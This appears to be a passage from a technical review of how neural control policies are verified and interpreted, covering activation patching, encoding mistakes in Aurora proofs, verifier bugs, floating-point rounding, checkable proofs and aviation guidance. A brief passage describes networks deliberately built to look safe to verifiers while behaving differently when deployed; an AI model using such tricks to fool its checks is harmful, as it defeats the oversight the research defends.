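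Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded a policy's activations during one task and copied many of them at once into the same policy while it faced a different scene and instruction. π0.5 followed the recorded path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. SmolVLA, a smaller policy, did so in 52.1% of its episodes, about what we'd expect if its movements resembled neither task in particular. The copied values covered every part of the planned movement, so the test's design alone would produce some replay.

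In a more informative test on a real arm, Grant and colleagues moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. The arm still went to the old position in all 50 trials, and closed on empty air or on another block if one was there. The copied activations therefore specified a place rather than an object.

### What would a guarantee require?

Even a successful edit establishes a cause only in the cases tested. For a small network, a verifier could extend the result to every state, since it can analyze an edited network like any other. In the braking policy, for example, removing the second unit never lowers the brake level in any state, because the network subtracts that unit's output, which is never negative. None of these studies proved a statement of this kind, and their largest networks are far too big for current verifiers to answer such broad questions.

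Another approach would be to list everything a network represents and show that nothing on the list leads to dangerous behaviour. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) calls this "enumerative safety" and describes it as an "ambitious dream". The list would have to be complete, but the features for one set of OpenVLA tasks leave about a fifth of the variation in the activations unexplained.

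Small reconstruction errors can matter too. Grant and colleagues trained an autoencoder for π0.5 that averaged activations over the 50 parts of each planned movement. Its reconstructions missed at most 5% of the variation in the data by the usual measure, but replacing the original activations with them cut the robot's success rate from 89.9% to 3.3%.

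## How far can an answer be trusted?

A proof is the strongest answer these methods can give, but people can still draw a wrong conclusion from one. Someone has to turn the question into a formula and describe the environment, a program has to search for counterexamples correctly, and someone has to interpret the result. Errors have occurred at each of these steps, including in published work on Aurora.

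### The property that whiRL got wrong

The disputed property is that Aurora eventually lowers its sending rate when delays stay low but at least half of all packets are lost. Formally, the neural network must output a negative value at some point in every such run.

Amir and colleagues reported a proof of this property for all infinite runs, but Reinfier returned the opposite result. Yang and colleagues contacted whiRL's developers, who confirmed that the published result was a mistake. Yang and colleagues attribute it to an incorrect encoding, meaning that whiRL passed the wrong query to its verifier.

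A second conflict concerns whether Aurora eventually raises its rate in excellent conditions. whiRL's first version found a run in which Aurora keeps lowering its rate until it reaches the minimum and stays there. Reinfier also falsified the property, but Amir and colleagues, using whiRL's second version, reported a proof. The same property can't be both proved and falsified for the same network, but the two versions of whiRL may have examined differently built networks, which could explain the conflict without an error.

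The confirmed mistake invalidates whiRL's proof about heavy loss, but it doesn't establish that Reinfier's encoding is right. Yang and colleagues' formula for liveness looks for a run of k states, all different, without the required action. The braking car shows two problems with this:

- The car that starts at v = 10 and g = 8 brakes in four different states in a row and then stops braking. With k = 4, the formula would count this run as a violation of "the car eventually stops braking", although the car does so one step later.
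- A car standing still at g = 1 stays in the same state forever and never brakes. This violates "the car eventually brakes", but with k = 2 or more the formula ignores the run because its states repeat.

A direct test on Aurora avoids both problems. An engineer can give the network a history of ten identical intervals from the heavy-loss range and compute the output. If the output is zero, the run can stay in that state forever, which refutes the property without a verifier.

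Reinfier can run a query on several verifiers and compare their results, which Yang and colleagues list as an advantage over whiRL. This protects against errors in a single verifier. But if the property is encoded incorrectly, every verifier gets the same wrong query, so their agreement is little evidence that the answer is correct. whiRL's error was found because a second group encoded the property again from its meaning.

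An engineer working alone can run two easy tests. The first is to use the verifier to search for any state that satisfies the property's condition. This reveals conditions that no state can satisfy, such as the misprinted latency range in Reinfier's intuitiveness examination. The second is to run the query on a policy that obviously breaks the property. For example, a network that always outputs 0 never lowers its rate, so if the verifier reports that the heavy-loss property holds for that network, the query must contain an error.

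Researchers also sometimes change the policy to suit the verifier. For whiRL, they retrained Aurora with ReLU units because the verifier did not accept tanh, and they trained a version of Pensieve that always picks the video quality level with the highest score. The original Pensieve picks a level at random, with a probability for each, so a proof that the new version never picks a certain level would not rule out that the original sometimes does.

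### When the model of the environment is wrong

Yang and colleagues write that Reinfier, whiRL and similar tools cannot handle randomness or unknown environments when answering questions about several steps. They suggest using overapproximation to handle randomness and building a model of the environment when it is unknown.

The heavy-loss property shows how much the model can matter. On a link with constant capacity and no buffer, the send ratio is Aurora's rate divided by the capacity. If Aurora sends at twice the capacity and outputs 0, the ratio stays at 2 and the run can repeat forever. If the output is positive, the rate and the ratio both rise, so the history has to change. The constraints in whiRL and Reinfier allow the history to repeat in both cases, because they don't model the link. With a positive output, this would require a link whose capacity grows exactly as fast as Aurora's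 rate.

An overapproximation allows everything that could happen, and possibly more. Suppose a wet road weakens the braking car's brakes by an unpredictable amount at each step:

v′ = v − βb, with β anywhere between 0.8 and 1

The earlier safety proof used the set of states in which g is positive and v − g is at most 4, but this set no longer works. At g = 0.2 and v = 4.2, a car on a dry road slows to 0.2 and keeps a gap of 0.15. With β = 0.8, it slows only to 1 and crashes.

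A different set does work, in which g is positive and v is at most 1.6g. The brake level never reaches its cap of 4 in these states, because v is at most 10 and v − g is therefore at most 3.75. There are two cases:

- If v is greater than g, the weakest braking gives v′ = 0.2v + 0.8g, which is at most 1.12g. The new gap is then at least g − 0.28g = 0.72g, so v′ is at most 1.56g′.
- If v is at most g, the car may not brake at all. The new gap is still at least 0.75g, so v′ is at most 1.34g′.

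The car therefore stays in the set and never crashes, however β varies within its range. The set includes every state with g = 8, so the proof covers every run that starts there, without using probabilities.

A wider range for β would cover more roads, but the proof fails if the range is too wide. If β can be 0 at every step, the brakes may never work, in which case a car that starts at v = 10 and g = 8 crashes in four steps. This counterexample is correct for the model, and an engineer has to judge whether it could happen on a real road.

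A monitor can also check the assumptions while the machine is running. Amir and colleagues mention earlier work that combines verification with runtime monitoring. In the car, a monitor could compare each drop in speed with the brake level, b. If the speed falls by less than 80% of b, the proof no longer applies, and the monitor switches control to a backup that brakes fully. But the monitor detects the problem only after a step has gone wrong, so the backup needs enough room to stop.

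A related technique, called a shield, replaces a dangerous action before the machine carries it out. Yang and colleagues point out that the replacement actions can lower performance. Some of the systems examined with whiRL already have hand-written rules that override the network, so a counterexample for the network alone may never affect the complete system.

### Bugs in the verifiers

When a verifier reports a proof and no other tool can find a counterexample, it is hard to tell whether the proof is correct. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) created test cases with known answers. They trained 26 small classifiers to give the wrong answer on certain chosen inputs and the right answer on nearby ones. This left 206 counterexamples that standard attacks could not find. A verifier that reports a proof in one of these cases is wrong.

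Three of the four verifiers tested made this mistake on some networks: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou, the verifier that whiRL relies on. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same two networks, both of which contain layers that average neighbouring values. Both verifiers compute bounds with the same software library, which treated each averaging window as starting where the last one ended, so they gave the same wrong answers. The library's developers have since fixed the bug.

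Marabou's false proofs were about two vision transformers, which process images, and a network with tanh units. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how it works with an external solver, but the exact cause is unknown. The 2024 version gave no false proofs on the networks it supports.

No tool gave a false proof for the fully connected ReLU networks, which are the closest to the small control policies in this field. But the tools had few chances to make this mistake. Those networks contained only 31 of the planted counterexamples, and the verifiers usually reached no verdict on these counterexamples within the limit of 100 seconds per case.

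### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most verifiers assume that the network calculates with exact real numbers, but computers round their results. In single precision, a common format that stores about seven significant digits, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 if the computer works from left to right, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. If it subtracts first, the result is 1. The order of additions can depend on the hardware and on how the work is divided among processors. The same network can therefore give slightly different outputs on two machines, or on the same machine at different times.

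Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that bounds can be correct for an ideal network, computed without rounding, and still be wrong for the deployed one. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't solve this, since the deployed network still rounds. They also built networks that look safe in the ideal case but behave differently in a particular computing environment, and these misled every verifier they tested. Someone has to design such a network, so the result is most worrying for an engineer who receives a network from an untrusted source.

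For ordinary networks, one precaution is to prove the property with a margin. In a weighted sum of n products, the rounding error in any order of addition is at most about

n × u × Σ |wᵢxᵢ|

where wᵢ are the weights, xᵢ are the inputs and u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision, or about 0.00000006. Suppose the products in one of Aurora's first-layer units have sizes that add up to 100. With 30 inputs, the error is at most about 0.0002. An engineer can carry such errors through the layers and require a margin larger than the total. This bound grows with the size of the numbers, so it may be too large to be useful for a network designed to exploit rounding.

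The braking property from the first section holds with no margin. At g = 1 and v = 2 the brake level is exactly 1, so the proof guarantees only that a rounded version brakes at almost 1.

Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative. It stores numbers as whole multiples of a small unit, which makes it possible to bound the rounding error.

Another option is to verify the program that computes the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general software verifiers on 912 problems of this kind, with 15 minutes for each. Most of the verdicts were inconclusive, and 3% were wrong. The most successful tool, CBMC, solved 371 problems correctly.

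### Proofs that a second program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check. It comes from a verifier, which is a large program built for speed, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes directly verifying a mature verifier as "close to infeasible". Instead, the verifier can output a proof, which a much simpler program then checks.

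For linear constraints, these proofs can be short. By a theorem called Farkas' lemma, a set of inequalities Ax ≤ c has no solution exactly when there is a list y of non-negative multipliers such that

yᵀA = 0 and yᵀc < 0

In other words, if we multiply each inequality by its number and add them up, the variables cancel and an impossible statement remains. Take the property that the braking policy brakes whenever g ≤ 1 and v ≥ 2. If both of the network's units are off, a counterexample would have to satisfy three inequalities:

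- g ≤ 1
- −v ≤ −2
- v − g ≤ 0

With multipliers of 1, 1 and 1, the inequalities add up to 0 ≤ −1, which is impossible, so this on-off pattern contains no counterexample. A complete proof deals with the other three patterns in a similar way. The checker needs only multiplication and addition, and it doesn't matter how the verifier found the multipliers.

*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) uses exact fractions for these checks, so rounding cannot make a false proof look valid. Marabou's own checker, by contrast, uses rounded arithmetic (*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, 2025). Researchers have therefore written a separate checker for Marabou's proofs in Imandra, a language in which they can also prove the checker correct.

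Few verifiers produce proofs so far, and each has used its own format. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that writes its proofs in a standard format, so that an independent program can check the result. The verifier produced valid proofs in the vast majority of tests.

The main practical obstacle is the size of the proofs. Each time the verifier treats a neuron's "on" and "off" states as separate cases, the proof gains a branch. The number of these splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025). The methods in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) made proofs about ten times smaller on several benchmarks.

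A checked proof protects against errors in the verifier's search. It would not have caught whiRL's mistake, because whiRL checked the wrong property and a proof of that property could still be valid. It would reveal an error like the one in the averaging layers only if the checker derived the constraints from the network itself instead of using the verifier's. It also doesn't solve the rounding problem, because these proofs are about an ideal network that computes without rounding.

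### Do people understand the answers?

Engineers often write properties of whole runs in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. Manganaris and colleagues describe a version called signal temporal logic, in which □ means "always" and ◇ with a time range means "at some point in this range". Small differences between formulas can change the meaning completely:

- □(close ⇒ ◇[0,2] brake) means that whenever the car is close to the one ahead, it brakes within two time units.
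- ◇[0,2](close ⇒ brake) means that at some point in the next two time units, the car is either braking or not close.

A car that is far away satisfies the second formula immediately, even if it later drives into the car ahead without braking.

In 2023, Siu, Leahy and Mann tested whether people can judge such specifications. They asked 62 participants, some of whom knew formal methods, whether sets of constraints would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag. The average accuracy was 45%. Participants tended to accept specifications, so they judged valid ones more accurately than invalid ones. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, and those who knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence.

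This weakens the usual assumption that a person can catch a badly written property by reading it. Example runs may help, because an engineer who sees a run that satisfies the second formula but ends in a crash can easily see the problem without knowing the symbols.

Specialists can misread results too. Yang and colleagues found the same breakpoint for Aurora lowering its rate "at once" as for lowering it "eventually", but took this as evidence that the safety property ("at once") is stricter than the liveness property ("eventually"). The safety property is stricter in general, but equal breakpoints are not evidence of that. The breakpoints may match because the search considered only one-step runs, where "eventually" and "at once" mean the same thing.

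There is limited evidence that explanations help people predict what a policy will do. RACCER's counterfactuals made people's predictions only slightly more accurate than a rival method's did, and the best videos in the study by Frost and colleagues raised accuracy only to about the level of guessing.

*BXRL* recommends comparing explanations through user studies with objective measures of success. Asking people whether they feel they understand a policy isn't enough, because an explanation can raise confidence more than accuracy. Suppose an explanation raises people's accuracy at predicting the policy's actions from 58% to 60%, and their average confidence from 70% to 90%. They would probably rate it as helpful, but they would also be more likely to rely on the policy when they shouldn't. In a good study, participants would predict what the policy does in situations they have not seen and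 state how confident they are in each prediction.

Yang and colleagues warn that methods like theirs could lead to "over-reliance and excessive trust", and recommend using several methods. The errors described in this section suggest that the methods should also differ at the step where a mistake is likely. A second verifier can help catch bugs in the first, but finding a badly worded property takes a second person or a set of example runs.

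### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance on machine learning in 2024 and proposed more formal specifications in late 2025. Under the 2024 guidance, developers should define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that the model meets each of its requirements. They should check the model after training and again after converting it for the aircraft's software and hardware. The system should also monitor whether its inputs stay within the defined conditions. The guidance covers supervised and unsupervised learning, where a model learns from a fixed set of data, but not yet reinforcement learning.

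A verified property fits this process well because it shows that a network meets a requirement throughout a stated range. Teuber and colleagues proved such properties for two collision-avoidance networks, but only for intruders in level flight and arithmetic without rounding. The second check, on the aircraft's own software and hardware, is the natural place to deal with rounding. A regulator would also need evidence that the equations of motion are accurate and that the formal property matches the written requirement.

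Breakpoints could help set the operating conditions. The properties that Zangooei and colleagues checked on Aurora held in the middle of the input ranges but not over the full ranges. A developer of a similar controller for an aircraft could declare the smaller ranges as its operating conditions, use a monitor to enforce them, and provide a backup for inputs outside them.

Sampled answers can support a claim about how often a policy fails if the samples come from realistic operating conditions. A surrogate can be used as evidence if it replaces the network, or if someone has proved a limit on how far the two differ. Importance scores, saliency maps and studies of activations can help engineers understand a failure or decide what to test next, but they don't establish that a policy meets a requirement. If any of these methods finds a counterexample and an engineer reproduces it on the actual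 system, that can be enough to show that the policy doesn't meet the requirement.
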